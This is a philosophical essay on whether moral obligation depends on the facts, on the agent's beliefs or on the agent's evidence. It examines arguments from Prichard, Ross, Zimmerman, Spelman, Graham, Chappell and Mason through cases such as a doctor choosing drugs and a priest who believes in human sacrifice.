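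The fact that nobody can know something is a duty does not show that it isn't one, just as a patient can have an illness that no doctor can detect. One might read Prichard as inferring the contrary, but he could not rely on that inference, because his own view makes some duties impossible to discover. He held that I have a duty to shout only if I think it likely enough that shouting will help, and in borderline cases I cannot tell whether I think it likely enough.

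A better version starts from the premise that we sometimes know what we ought to do. If objectivism implies that we never know this, then objectivism is false. *H. A. Prichard's Moral Epistemology* (1988), a dissertation that defends a theory based on Prichard's lecture, calls this the "Argument From Knowledge". The argument is valid, and it allows for some duties that nobody can discover.

Prichard's argument is weak because it sets a very high standard for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a lecture in which he offered the claim that motion is absolute as one of the few things we can really be said to know, though he liked to provoke his audiences. By ordinary standards, a borrower standing at his friend's door with the book in his hand knows that he can return it. An objectivist can therefore say that we often know our duties, though she must admit that we know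 them less often than we suppose, especially if she thinks every distant result of an act counts. But when a decision is hard, people do say that they don't know what they ought to do. Ross listed this among the points in favour of objectivism, because if duty depended on what we think, we could always discover it by reflecting on what we think.

Prichard also had an example that doesn't require a high standard of knowledge. A driver is about to turn from a side road into a main road. Objectivism implies that he has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic, so if he slows down and finds the road empty, he should conclude that he had no such duty. Prichard thought this conflicted with how we think about every precaution we take to protect someone else. But the driver's case resembles Jill's, and an objectivist can give the same reply. Slowing down for an empty road is at worst a trivial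 mistake, and anyone who cares how serious her mistakes are will prefer it to risking a collision.

Prichard also found a difficulty with the subjective view. Thinking that a shout will revive someone does not give the shout any power to revive him, so it is hard to see how thinking so could make the shout obligatory. He replied that obligation is a property of the person, not of the act. An obligation exists whether or not the person goes on to act, so it cannot belong to an act that may never happen. A fact about a person, however, can easily depend on what he thinks.

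### Guiding action

A duty cannot help a person choose if she cannot identify it. Smith notes that many philosophers consider guiding choices a main function of moral theory, or even the main one. She compares Pete, the security guard who has to choose between the stairs and the elevators, with another guard, Tom. Both accept a moral code that requires them to save the people in the building. Tom is certain, though mistaken, that the stairs are the only safe way out, so he can apply the code. Pete has only probabilities, which the code does not cover, so he needs a second standard, subjective rightness. Its purpose, as Smith puts it in her paper on reasonable beliefs, is to give people a moral status they are capable of discerning.

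Smith argues that an objectivist who uses only objective wrongness and blame can account for Tom's case but not Pete's. Tom is excused because he believed he was doing the objectively right thing. Pete has no such belief, because he is unsure which route will save people. Yet he is not to blame either, and the natural explanation is that he made the better choice given what he believed.

Smith keeps objective rightness alongside subjective rightness. Those she calls "Remodeling" theorists abandon objective rightness because, they argue, a standard that depends on facts unknown to an agent cannot guide that agent. Only the Remodeling theorists use the need for guidance as an argument against objectivism itself.

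Graham doubts that the argument has been made precise enough to assess, because its defenders haven't specified who must be able to use a moral theory for it to be true. A small child without the concepts of right and wrong can't use any theory, and neither can an adult who makes a logical mistake whenever she applies a general principle to a particular case. If the requirement covers only people who have the concepts and reason tolerably well, its defenders must explain why it excludes everyone else.

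Graham also denies that objective theories are useless under uncertainty. For example, Lopez knows that pressing a button is equally likely to produce more utility than doing nothing or to make no difference. If she comes to believe that she ought to maximise utility, she will press it, and her theory will have guided her. In harder cases she can combine the theory with a reasonable decision theory. A critic may object that the moral theory is then not guiding her by itself, but Graham replies that no theory does, because even a subjectivist needs logic to work out what to do from a principle.

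But a decision theory, unlike logic, is not neutral about how much risk to take. When Harry chooses between minimax and expected value, he determines how much danger his patient Renee will face. Someone investing her own savings can choose whichever rule suits her temperament, but a doctor choosing a rule for a patient seems to be making a moral decision. An objectivist has to classify that decision as non-moral.

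The demand for guidance creates a different problem for subjectivists. Facts-only subjectivism implies that the second priest ought to spare the prisoner, because the true moral standard forbids the killing. But he has no idea that it does, so facts-only subjectivism is no more useful to him than objectivism. If a theory of obligation must be usable by every agent, whatever her errors, only full subjectivism qualifies. But full subjectivism implies that the priest ought to do what he already thinks best, so it gives him no reason to reconsider. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), warns that a sense of "ought" risks becoming trivial if it is based on instructions that anyone could follow infallibly.

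### Advice and new information

Obligation also matters when we advise other people or look back on our own choices, and objectivists base arguments on these uses. Spelman discusses two from Graham's "In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation" (2010).

The first argument develops a remark in Ross's *The Right and the Good*. Graham says that when we learn something new and change our minds about what we ought to do, we think we have discovered what our obligation was all along, not that it has changed.

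Elinor Mason and Spelman reply that we talk both ways. If somebody tells Luke that the labels on his syringes are swapped, he may well think that a moment ago he was obligated to use one syringe and now he is obligated to use the other. Spelman suggests that we usually say "all along" when we think we should have known better from the start, and gives the example of racists and sexists who change their views.

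This suggestion helps with Luke but is awkward for a full subjectivist. If the second priest came to see that no god deserves a prisoner's life, he would say that he had been wrong to kill the earlier prisoners too, not that his duty had changed that morning. Graham's argument therefore seems stronger when the mistake was moral than when it was factual.

His second argument is about advice. Phoebe has promised Kenneth that she will turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6 p.m., but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. She asks you what she is morally obliged to do, and you tell her to turn on the light. Your answer seems true, but neither Phoebe's beliefs nor her evidence supported it, so only objectivism seems able to explain why it was true.

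Zimmerman replies that you have told her a falsehood that it was your duty to tell. Mason replies that you have spoken elliptically, and meant that the evidence from *your* point of view favours turning on the light. Spelman points out, more simply, that once you have spoken, Phoebe has evidence that it is 6 p.m., so prospectivists and subjectivists can then agree that she ought to turn on the light. "Perspectivists" such as Benjamin Kiesewetter can give the same answer. Like Zimmerman, Kiesewetter makes wrongness depend mainly on the agent's evidence. Since Phoebe has not acted yet, perspectivists can say that your advice concerns what she ought to do once she has heard it.

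Prichard had given a similar account of political argument. A thinks he ought to vote for X, and B argues that X and Y will not behave in office as A expects. B seems to be correcting A's mistake about his duty, but on Prichard's account B is trying to change A's opinion so that voting for Y will *become* A's duty. This account is consistent, but it describes B's aim strangely, because it implies that A was right about his duty until B persuaded him otherwise.

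Spelman sets aside the effect of speaking by changing the story so that you judge that Phoebe ought to turn on the light but say nothing. He then compares her with Ashley, who has promised to meet Brad at a diner at noon. Ashley has good evidence that someone who wants to stop her is waiting at the front entrance, so she uses the side entrance, where he catches her. Objectivism implies that she acted wrongly, since she could have kept her promise by using the front entrance. Spelman finds this implausible. If a promise requires only that we do what seems most likely to keep it, Phoebe may have done everything she had to.

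An objectivist can reply that Ashley is a blameless wrongdoer, and Spelman admits that this answer is not obviously mistaken. He claims only that we have no more reason to accept your silent judgement about Phoebe than to reject it.

The judgement is more tempting if Phoebe has been careless. Suppose she knows she should use a watch but prefers to tell the time by the sun, and so misses 6 p.m. Spelman thinks she did wrong by not using the watch, but not by leaving the light off. He says an objectivist who condemns both counts one violation as two.

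Spelman treats medical advice differently. If a better-informed colleague tells Jill that she ought to prescribe drug B, he accepts the statement as true but takes it to be about what would be best, not about her obligation. Jill wants medical information, but people who want moral advice tend to ask for something else. For example, someone who finds a valuable object in the street may describe the situation as he sees it and ask a friend how far he must go to trace the owner, without expecting the friend to supply missing facts.

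Chappell points out that advisers who know more than the agent, but still not everything, also tell people what they "ought" to do. Suppose an engineer at the flooded mine picks up a signal that makes it 95 percent likely that the miners are in the first shaft. Blocking that shaft is the best bet if the probability is above 90 percent, so she tells the rescuers that they ought to block it. If the miners are actually in the second shaft, objectivism implies that her statement was false, even though a good adviser would have said the same thing. In conversations like this, "ought" seems to depend on the speaker's information. That undermines Graham's use of advice, but it doesn't support subjectivism, since the engineer isn't describing what the rescuers believe.

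### Liability to punishment

John Stuart Mill wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that a person ought to be punished for doing it, whether by law, public opinion or his own conscience. Spelman uses this connection between wrongness and punishment to argue against objectivism.

Spelman begins with other kinds of obligation. A child must finish her Brussels sprouts or spend the evening in her room. A person in Colorado must not steal a DVD, and the state may fine or imprison him if he does. Catholics must attend mass on All Saints' Day or commit a mortal sin. Anyone who violates one of these obligations is "subject to punishment", by which Spelman means that some norm permits someone to punish her. If no one may punish a child for refusing to eat her broccoli, he thinks that her parents have commanded her to eat it but have not obligated her to.

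Someone who breaks an unjust law can be subject to punishment without deserving it. But moral obligations are always just, so Spelman concludes that anyone who violates one deserves punishment, even if punishing her would do no good. If a doctor prescribes a drug that she believes, without negligence, will cure her patient, and it kills him, objectivism implies that she violated a moral obligation. She plainly does not deserve punishment, so objectivism must be false.

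The doubtful step is from violating a just obligation to deserving punishment. Spelman supports it with seat-belt laws. A man who thinks these laws unjust may deny that people who break them deserve punishment, but he will change his mind once we convince him that the laws are just. That is plausible for people who knowingly leave their belts off, but much less so for a driver whose buckle clicks shut and then fails to hold because of a hidden fault. If the law requires a fastened belt, she has broken a just law, yet she deserves no punishment because she has an excuse.

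Spelman needs to show that morality has no room for excuses of this kind. Elsewhere in the dissertation he argues that legal systems need excuses because lawmakers cannot write laws that are never too demanding, whereas the moral law does not need them because it has no human author and is perfect. One of his reasons is that the moral law's purpose, unlike that of ordinary law, "is not to guide action". A subjectivist who accepts this reason can no longer appeal to guidance against the objectivist. An objectivist will not agree that a perfect morality would require of people only what they have reason to think it requires, since that is the point in dispute.

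### "Ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers accept that a person cannot be obligated to do what she is unable to do. Zimmerman uses this principle against subjectivism. Spelman gives the example of a teacher who believes the best thing she can do is persuade her students to give money to Oxfam. If nothing she could say would persuade them, subjectivism seems to give her an obligation she cannot fulfil.

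Spelman adds the condition that an agent must do what she believes is best only if she is able to do it. He notes, as Graham does, that prospectivism needs a similar condition, because evidence about what a person can do may also be misleading. A small drawback is that ability is an objective matter, so Spelman's amended view is no longer purely subjectivist in Graham's terms.

Prichard solved the problem by arguing that we are never obliged to produce a result, only to "set ourselves" to produce it. A man who has become paralysed without knowing it cannot move his hand, but he can still try, and his attempt feels to him just like a successful one. Ross agreed, and inferred that someone whose life is in danger can claim at most that I exert myself to save it, not that I succeed.

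If our duties are duties to try, as Prichard concludes, it is easier to believe that they don't depend on results. But an objectivist can also accept that our duties are duties to try, and say that a person ought to make whichever available attempt would in fact turn out best.

She has more trouble if "can" means more than physical ability. Jill can pick up drug B and hand it to John, but she cannot give him the cure *knowing* that it is the cure. Similarly, someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe cannot open it at will, though she is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers. Ross relied on a principle of this stronger kind, that nobody has a duty unless he can fulfil it while knowing, or at least believing, that it is his duty.

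This principle led Ross to a more subjective account than the argument about ignorance of fact did. A person with false moral views cannot do what the true standard requires while believing that it is his duty. Ross therefore made duty depend on the agent's moral opinions as well as his factual ones. He acknowledged that this "double dose of subjectivity" might seem dangerous, and called that the strongest apparent objection to his account.

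The second priest can put down the knife, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" allows him a duty to spare the prisoner. Ross's principle does not, because the priest cannot spare the prisoner in the belief that he is doing his duty. But it is not obvious why a duty should have to meet this condition. If the priest spared the prisoner out of pity, the prisoner would still get everything he was owed. Ross replies that if a man says he had no idea that something was his duty, it is a poor answer to tell him that he might have done it from some other motive. The man's ignorance is a reason not to blame him, but it shows that he had no duty only if duty and blame go together, which objectivists deny.

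### Having no beliefs, or never being wrong

Full subjectivism can sound circular, as if an act became right by being thought right. Ross agreed that nothing can acquire a characteristic by being thought to have it, but he distinguished an act's suitability to the agent's circumstances from its suitability to the agent's opinion. An act that the agent thinks suits his circumstances does suit his opinion, even if he is mistaken about the circumstances, and on Ross's account its suitability to his opinion makes it his duty. Spelman avoids the circle in much the same way. He holds that an agent ought to do what she believes is best, but that her belief does not determine what is best.

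Zimmerman also asks us to suppose that a person always knows what she believes and knows that subjectivism is true. Then whenever she has a belief about what is best, she knows what she ought to do. He thinks this "makes a mockery" of a conscientious person's inquiry into her duty, since whatever conclusion she reached would be correct.

Spelman replies that we don't always know what we believe, because some of our beliefs are dispositions that take work to bring to mind. Most people also don't know which theory of obligation is true. Even someone who knew both her own beliefs and the true theory would have a reason to keep asking questions. A conscientious doctor wants her patient to recover, so she will consult a colleague even if she is sure what she is obligated to do at the moment. A vegetarian whose host serves her a hamburger may believe it would be best to eat it, since refusing would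 be awkward and probably spare no animal, and still wonder whether she is right.

Ross had explained that a person with time to think should keep considering until she must act, or until she judges that more thought would not help, rather than act on her first opinion.

These replies give a subjectivist good reasons to inquire into what would be best. But her obligation follows from whatever she concludes, so she doesn't need to deliberate about it separately. That is an odd result for a view defended on the grounds that it makes obligation useful to people deciding what to do.

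Zimmerman also objects that, on the subjective view, someone who does not believe that any act is best has no obligations. If so, a person could avoid wrongdoing by not attending to her situation. Spelman answers that this is hard, because we can rarely avoid forming some view of what would be best. If a person believes she ought to think the matter over, she is obligated to do so. Spelman accepts that a person who has no belief about that either has no obligations, and does not find this especially implausible.

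Spelman's view seems less plausible in a concrete case. Suppose a babysitter becomes absorbed in her phone while a toddler is in the bath, and no thought about the child crosses her mind. Spelman can say that the babysitter still has a standing belief that toddlers in baths need watching and that it would be best to watch this one. But suppose she has never thought about what babysitting involves and has no such belief. Spelman's view then implies that she has no duty to look up. A prospectivist can say that she does have this duty, if what she can see and hear counts as evidence she has. An objectivist can say so without that condition.

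### Two "oughts" or one question

Objectivists and subjectivists can each explain some of what we use the concept of obligation for, so perhaps we have two concepts. Smith reports that philosophers in the early twentieth century distinguished objective from subjective rightness to deal with cases like Tom's. His instruction to use the stairs seems wrong when we think about the deaths and right when we think about what he believed. If "right" has two senses, these judgements do not conflict. Graham cites Andrew Sepielli as a recent philosopher who uses this strategy to argue that the two sides are talking past each other.

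Chappell gives the objective and subjective "ought" different functions. The objective "ought" identifies the most desirable decision, the one an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The subjective "ought" identifies the most sensible decision given the available evidence, and someone who departs from it shows a failing as an agent.

Spelman disagrees. He accepts that we can define Jill's "objective obligation" as the obligation she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, but he thinks this isn't a kind of obligation, just as a toy unicorn isn't a kind of unicorn.

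Graham also rejects the proposal, but for a different reason. He says that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, not two or a muddle of both.

Chappell doubts that her question has a single right answer. He thinks she is asking what she should do relative to the relevant evidence, and there is no fact about which evidence is relevant, because that varies with who is assessing the answer. On his view, she ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, such as how well John does, and she settles her deliberation by choosing the best prospect of getting it. He asks whether anyone on either side would deny this.

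He also denies that a conscientious person's ultimate concern is to avoid wrongdoing. Suppose that tomorrow you will be able to help someone a lot, a little or not at all, and you expect that you will wrongly help only a little. You then learn that you may lose the first two options through no fault of your own. If you lost them, you would do nothing wrong by not helping. If your ultimate concern were to avoid wrongdoing, you should welcome the news, but a decent person would be sorry to hear it.

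Chappell's account leaves little to dispute in Jill's case. She knows that drug A is the sensible choice but not the best treatment, and she can act without deciding whether to call that choice wrong. The second priest's case is different, because we cannot say what he subjectively ought to do until we decide whether his moral beliefs, or his evidence about morality, should count. Unlike Jill, he also sees no gap between the most desirable act and the most sensible one. He asks the single question that Graham describes, and answers that it would be wrong to let the prisoner live. Objectivists and facts-only subjectivists think that his answer is false, while full subjectivists have to accept that it is true.

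## The human sacrifice objection and the subjectivist replies

If full subjectivism is true, the second priest is right to conclude that he must not let the prisoner live. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the view:

1. If subjectivism is true, a person ought to do whatever she believes is her best option.
2. The second priest believes that killing the prisoner is his best option.
3. So if subjectivism is true, the second priest ought to kill the prisoner.
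4. The second priest ought not to kill the prisoner.
5. Therefore, subjectivism is false.

The argument is valid as long as "ought" has the same meaning in every line. Someone who thinks there are two "oughts" could say that the priest subjectively ought to kill and objectively ought not to, and that these claims do not conflict. But Spelman doubts that "moral obligation" has an objective sense, so he cannot give this answer. Facts-only subjectivists can reject the first line, because they judge the priest's options by the true moral standard, not his own.

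The argument is weaker when applied to the first priest, who kills to keep the sun alight. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked on what basis anyone could condemn a society that sacrifices children to its god. The philosophers Nicholas D. Smith and Allen Stairs (2010) both replied that the practice is plainly wrong, but Stairs added that people's factual beliefs affect how we should judge them. A parent who casts a spell over a dying child instead of allowing a blood transfusion is tragically mistaken, but is nothing like a parent who delays calling an ambulance in the hope that the child will die. He then imagined a society that believes sacrifice purifies certain chosen children and brings them eternal happiness. Parents there might take part because they love their children.

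Stairs is discussing how to judge these parents, not whether they ought to go through with the rite. Still, a subjectivist can say that they and the first priest would act differently if they knew the facts, as he says about Chen and the light switch. The second priest already knows the facts, so it is much harder to deny that he ought not to kill.

Zimmerman makes the same objection with the example of Hitler. If Hitler believed that commanding mass murder was best, subjectivism implies that he did nothing wrong. Spelman quotes Zimmerman, who finds it grotesque that "such a perverse belief could render mass murder morally permissible".

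He uses "permissible" where the argument about the priest uses "ought", but the difference does not matter because, on the subjectivist view, believing that an act is best makes it both obligatory and permissible. The priest is a clearer example, though, because Hitler also had many false beliefs about the facts, such as that Jews were conspiring against Germany, and because, as Spelman points out, we cannot be sure whether Hitler thought his orders were best or how he came to think so.

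Spelman rejects the fourth line of the argument and accepts that a careful enough priest would do nothing wrong. Prospectivists can accept the whole argument and make obligation depend on evidence instead. Mason (2019) rejects the first line. She keeps a subjective account of obligation but applies it only to people with an adequate grasp of morality.

### Spelman's comparison with an opponent of vaccines

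Spelman admits that his view sounds grotesque when applied to Hitler but denies that it is. He describes a man who believes that vaccines are dangerous and urges other parents not to vaccinate their children. The man's evidence strongly suggests that vaccines are harmless and that widespread immunity is much more valuable than he would admit. He is therefore not doing what is best, or even what his evidence suggests is best. Yet Spelman is not inclined to call the man's behaviour immoral. Given what the man believes, it would be immoral for him *not* to discourage other parents. If he has done anything wrong, it was in forming his beliefs.

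This man resembles the first priest, since both try to protect people from a danger that does not exist. The second priest is more like a father in an imaginary case from Clayton Littlejohn's critical notice of Zimmerman's book. The father must choose between two vaccines for his daughter. Both protect equally well against cervical cancer, but one also protects against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. He counts the extra protection as a drawback because it would make premarital sex safer, so he chooses the other vaccine.

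The father may be wrong to think that the risk of infection will deter his daughter, but his main mistake is to value her abstinence more than her health. Littlejohn thinks we know that this man fails to do what he should as a father. If so, his sincerity does not clear him, though sincerity seems to clear the opponent of vaccines. Spelman needs a reason to treat the two mistakes alike, and his example does not give one.

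### Carelessness in forming the belief

Subjectivists can still criticise a killer for how he formed his belief. Spelman says that Hitler may have done wrong in coming to believe that mass murder was best, even if he did nothing wrong in acting on that belief. A critic might object that Hitler's orders, not his belief, caused the murders. Spelman replies that Hitler would probably not have given the orders unless he thought they were best. Because people tend to act on their beliefs, they have a very serious obligation to form them carefully.

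This sounds like an objective obligation, one that people have whatever they believe. Spelman answers that almost everyone believes in it. We would struggle to find someone who did not care whether others formed their beliefs carefully, or who thought everyone except himself should be careful. He sees no reason to think Hitler was different.

But the second priest may believe, as his religion has taught him, that questioning the god is a sin and that the best way to learn what it deserves is to trust his tradition completely. If so, subjectivism implies that he was obligated *not* to examine his belief. Spelman's answer therefore fails for him, though it works for a priest who thinks he should look into the matter and never bothers.

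Other people with false moral views may not have been careless. *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* (Mason 2015) discusses ancient slaveholders and JoJo, a character created by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo is a dictator's son who takes his father as a role model and grows up to have people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Mason doubts that every morally ignorant person who deserves blame is at fault for how they formed their beliefs. JoJo learned his values from a parent, as most children do. If he still deserves blame, the obvious reason is what he does to his victims.

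Spelman's answer also leaves out the prisoner. Suppose two priests form the same belief with the same carelessness. One kills his prisoner, while the other's prisoner escapes on the way to the altar. On Spelman's account, both priests have done the same wrong. Perhaps they deserve equal blame, since only luck separates them. But the dead man's family would say that the first priest wronged him by killing him, not by reasoning badly years earlier.

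### A priest who took care

Suppose the priest did form his belief carefully. He questioned his teachers, listened to foreigners who thought the rite was monstrous, reflected for years, and still concluded that the god deserved human sacrifices.

Spelman considers a careful Hitler and suggests that even he would probably realise that his orders might be terribly immoral. If he also thought that people should hedge against such a risk, he would act wrongly by giving the orders anyway. But Spelman accepts that if Hitler never considered the possibility, or saw no need to hedge, he did nothing wrong at any stage. The same must then be true of the careful priest.

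Spelman does not find this implausible, and again compares the case to vaccines. If someone who forms his beliefs responsibly does no wrong by discouraging vaccination, then a Hitler who formed his beliefs responsibly does no wrong by commanding mass murder. Spelman thinks this verdict sounds so bad because evidence hardly ever decisively supports a perverse moral belief, so actual people who hold such beliefs are almost always guilty of some wrongdoing. He thinks we should therefore distrust our intuitions about the rare person who is not.

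But if rarity were enough to discredit our intuitions about a case, Spelman could not use the hotel guest whose fire alarm sets off a bomb as evidence against objectivism. His explanation also relies on the claim that people with perverse moral beliefs are almost always guilty, which subjectivism does not support. On his own view, believing something against the evidence is wrong only if the person thinks it would be better to form the belief in some other way, so someone who ignores the evidence with a clear conscience does nothing wrong.

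Full subjectivism also has a strange implication about a priest who spares his victim. Suppose he raises the knife, still convinced that the god deserves blood, but pities the prisoner and lets him go. According to full subjectivism, he has violated a moral obligation because he failed to do what he believes is best. On Spelman's view of obligation and punishment, he therefore deserves to be punished for sparing the prisoner. Even someone willing to excuse a sincere killer may find that hard to accept.

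### Stopping the killer, and doing what is best

A subjectivist does not have to let the killing go ahead. Spelman notes that it would be permissible for someone else to stop Hitler, as long as that person believed stopping him was best. By the same reasoning, a temple guard who is horrified by the rite may seize the priest's knife.

However, this permission depends entirely on what the guard believes. If he thinks the rite is sacred and that it is best to help, he ought to hold the prisoner down. If he thinks it best never to interfere with a priest, he ought to stand and watch. Someone who believes it best to break up a harmless wedding has as much permission to do so as the guard has to stop the killing. One would expect the guard's permission to depend on the fact that the prisoner is about to die, but under subjectivism that fact is relevant only if the guard believes it is.

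Spelman can also appeal to the distinction between what is obligatory and what is best. He accepts that, with some further assumptions, subjectivism implies that people rarely act wrongly and that we are rarely justified in saying they have. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because we can still often justifiably say that people failed to do what is morally best. A subjectivist who calls Hitler's orders permissible therefore need not call them good.

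Spelman adds that this does not rule out criticising Hitler for giving them. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that "we cannot criticize" the opponent of vaccines for acting on his beliefs. Perhaps he means that we may criticise an act for being far from the best available without accusing the agent of doing wrong.

Saying that sparing the prisoner would be far better may satisfy someone who cares mainly about how things turn out. But the prisoner thinks the priest has a duty not to kill him, not just that sparing him would be generous, and full subjectivism implies that the priest has no such duty.

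### Evidence instead of belief

Prospectivists avoid these results by denying that obligation depends on belief. Spelman himself defends prospectivism at one point in his dissertation, while arguing against objectivism. He asks us to assume that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, was a thoughtful man who believed, even after reflection, that facilitating genocide was at least permissible. Surely Himmler still violated a moral obligation, and objectivists can explain why. Spelman calls this the best argument for objectivism. He replies that prospectivists can explain the violation too, since Himmler's evidence presumably suggested that genocide was not permissible, but he admits that subjectivists cannot explain it.

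But suppose that Himmler's evidence supported his view. Whether he violated an obligation then depends on whether his evidence about morality counts. It does on full-blown prospectivism but not on half-hearted prospectivism. In Spelman's example, utilitarianism is true, but someone's evidence suggests both that killing an innocent person will save three others and that killing innocent people is always wrong. Half-hearted prospectivism implies that she ought to kill, while full-blown prospectivism implies that she ought not to.

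The two kinds of prospectivism give the opposite verdicts about a second priest, whose upbringing supports the rite. Everyone he admires approves of it, he grew up with stories in praise of it, and he has never met anyone who objects. Half-hearted prospectivism implies that he ought to spare the prisoner, because he has accurate evidence about what the killing will do, and the killing is wrong by the true moral standard, whatever his teachers told him. The first priest's upbringing matters more on this view, since it may have given him good evidence that the sun will fail.

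Full-blown prospectivism implies that the second priest ought to kill if his upbringing gives him good enough evidence that the god deserves blood. Spelman prefers this view to half-hearted prospectivism, and he accepts a similar result about Himmler. He does not find it plausible that Himmler violated an obligation if all of Himmler's evidence favoured genocide and he formed his beliefs responsibly. But Spelman doubts that any real adult has ever had such evidence, because people can think their evidence supports genocide when it does not.

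Whether the priest has such evidence depends on what counts as evidence about morality. If the prisoner's terror is evidence that killing him is wrong, and is so strong that no amount of teaching could outweigh it, the priest ought to spare him. But if everyone has equally strong evidence for every moral truth, full-blown prospectivism gives the same verdicts as the half-hearted kind. If the word of trusted teachers can outweigh the prisoner's terror, a bad enough education can give the priest a duty to kill him.

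The evidence for the rite does not even have to be decisive. As Littlejohn explains, the best option on Zimmerman's account is the one with the highest "expectable value", which takes account of the agent's evidence about what is valuable as well as about what will happen. Suppose that giving the god blood is worth 1,000 if the god deserves it and nothing if it doesn't, and that killing the prisoner has a cost of 100 either way. If the priest's evidence gives a probability of p that the god deserves blood, then:

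expectable value of killing = 1,000p − 100

Sparing the prisoner has an expectable value of 0, so killing him has the higher expectable value whenever p is greater than 0.1. Even if the priest's evidence made it 85 percent likely that the god deserves nothing, full-blown prospectivism would still give him a duty to kill. So Spelman's point that evidence rarely gives decisive support to perverse moral beliefs does little to defend the view.

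This is awkward for Zimmerman, who treats uncertainty about value the same way as uncertainty about facts. Spelman credits Alastair Norcross with noticing that Zimmerman's worry about Hitler may threaten prospectivism too. Littlejohn draws a similar lesson from the case of the father and the vaccines, worrying that as an agent's moral views get further from the truth, prospectivism will end up "sanctioning wrongdoing". Anyone who finds it grotesque that a perverse belief could make mass murder permissible should find it almost as grotesque that a perverse education could.

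Full-blown prospectivists must also consider a Himmler who ignored or avoided evidence against his view. If the evidence he was left with supported genocide, their theory implies that he violated no obligation by taking part. Spelman suggests that they locate the wrong earlier, and compares Himmler to Edward, a dermatologist who watches sports instead of keeping up with research. When a patient arrives with a rare condition, Edward has no time to catch up, so he prescribes the drug he learned about in medical school. It harms her, and he would have known to use a different one if he had read recent studies.

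According to the prospectivist, Edward violated an obligation by not reading the research, so he is to blame for prescribing the wrong drug. But he was still obligated to prescribe it, given the evidence he had by then. Likewise, a negligent Himmler could be to blame for facilitating genocide without violating an obligation by doing it. Spelman thinks we have trouble intuitively separating the claim that an act was wrong from the claim that the agent is to blame for it.

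Half-hearted prospectivists do not need this reply, because the evidence that Himmler avoided was about morality and they apply the true moral standard anyway. Spelman cannot use it to defend subjectivism, because he argues later in the dissertation that a person is to blame for an act only if she believed she had a better option. If Himmler thought facilitating genocide was the best thing he could do, Spelman's view implies that Himmler was not even to blame for it. At most, Himmler was to blame for earlier carelessness that he thought he should avoid.

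### Mason's appeal to trying

Mason, a prospectivist in earlier work, now connects obligation more closely to what the agent is trying to do. In her view, to act rightly is to try to do well by "Morality", her term for the true morality or something close to it, and to act wrongly is to fail to try hard enough. Carlsson (2021), in *A Review of Elinor Mason's Ways to be Blameworthy*, explains that trying involves both a general outlook and taking the steps the agent believes are most likely to succeed. The agent must also know that she is trying, though this knowledge can stay in the background.

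Trying in this sense requires more than having a belief and acting on it. In a review of Mason's *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Chad Flanders quotes her remark that "belief is static whereas trying is dynamic, continuous". Someone who is really trying to do well stays alert to the possibility that she is mistaken. A priest who refuses on principle to examine his belief would probably not count as trying, even if he sees nothing wrong with refusing. Mason, unlike Spelman, can therefore criticise him.

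A person also cannot try to do well by morality unless she has some understanding of it. In a review of the same book, Björnsson and Bykvist (2020) explain why Mason needs this condition. She wants people who do what they subjectively ought to do to deserve praise, but someone who conscientiously follows a terrible moral code does not deserve ordinary praise. Her account of subjective obligation therefore covers only people with an adequate, though not perfect, grasp of morality. More objective standards apply to everyone else. These standards describe moral ideals and failures to meet them but do not give anyone genuine instructions about what to do.

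Mason distinguishes two kinds of blame in a similar way. When we blame someone in the ordinary way, we expect her to recognise that she did wrong and to feel remorse. We cannot expect this from someone who has no grasp of morality, so we can blame him only in a "detached" way, with reactions such as anger, repugnance or contempt. In Flanders's phrase, Mason's account is "not subjective all the way down".

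The account treats the two priests differently. The first priest understands that human lives matter and kills only because he thinks everyone will starve otherwise. If he is trying as hard as he can to do well by morality, he does what he subjectively ought to do. If the second priest lacks an adequate grasp of morality, his belief that killing is best does not give him a duty to kill. Mason can therefore reject the objection's first line without accepting that the second priest ought to kill.

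But Mason cannot easily say that the priest has a duty to spare the prisoner. Björnsson and Bykvist report that, in her view, a person's "genuine" obligations are the subjective ones, and this priest has none. The killing is wrong by an objective standard, but that standard gives him no guidance about what to do. Mason can therefore accept the objection's fourth line, that he ought not to kill, only in this weaker sense.

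It is also unclear how much Mason's account relies on the truth of the moral standard. In *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* (2024), she explains that subjective obligation must be relative to some morality, "so I choose the broad one that happens to be ours". She assumes that ours is roughly correct but says that nothing depends on this. If so, a philosopher in the priest's society could choose the morality that happens to be *theirs*. The second priest understands that morality very well, so the philosopher could conclude that this priest ought to kill. To rule this out, Mason needs a reason to prefer our morality to theirs, and the best reason would be that ours is closer to the truth.

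### How much of morality the priest must understand

The second priest may understand a good deal of morality. He could be honest, loyal to his friends and gentle with his children, but mistaken about what the god deserves. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argues that people like this create a problem for Mason, because someone can understand morality overall and still have serious gaps in their understanding.

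In her book, Mason says that ordinary blame reminds a wrongdoer of something she already knows. But if her wrongdoing falls within one of the gaps, she does not know, even deep down, that it is wrong. She therefore does not seem to have failed by her own lights, as Mason's account of ordinary blame requires. Yet Mason wants to blame this wrongdoer in the ordinary way because the wrongdoer has a good enough grasp of morality overall.

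Mason replies that such a person need not already know that her act is wrong, as long as she *should* have known, meaning that she could have reached a better view from the basic moral ideas she already accepts if she had tried harder. Mason's example is an otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic. Laziness or a blind spot may stop her from noticing that one of her views does not fit with the rest. JoJo could not find the truth by trying harder, though he might with extensive education. Mason thinks most people who hold sexist, racist or homophobic views are more like the aunt than like JoJo.

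Carlsson raises a difficulty for this idea of what someone should have known. If a person's moral knowledge is only in the background when she acts, she may be unable to use it to decide what to do. She could then agree that she should have acted differently by her own standards but still claim to have an excuse.

Mason's reply suggests a way to assess the second priest. Suppose he would refuse to kill an innocent man to honour a king because he thinks no king deserves such a gift. He could then have asked why a god should be different, and if he never bothered to ask, he should have known better. But if everything he values depends on what the god is owed, he has no independent values that could lead him to question the sacrifice, and his case is closer to JoJo's.

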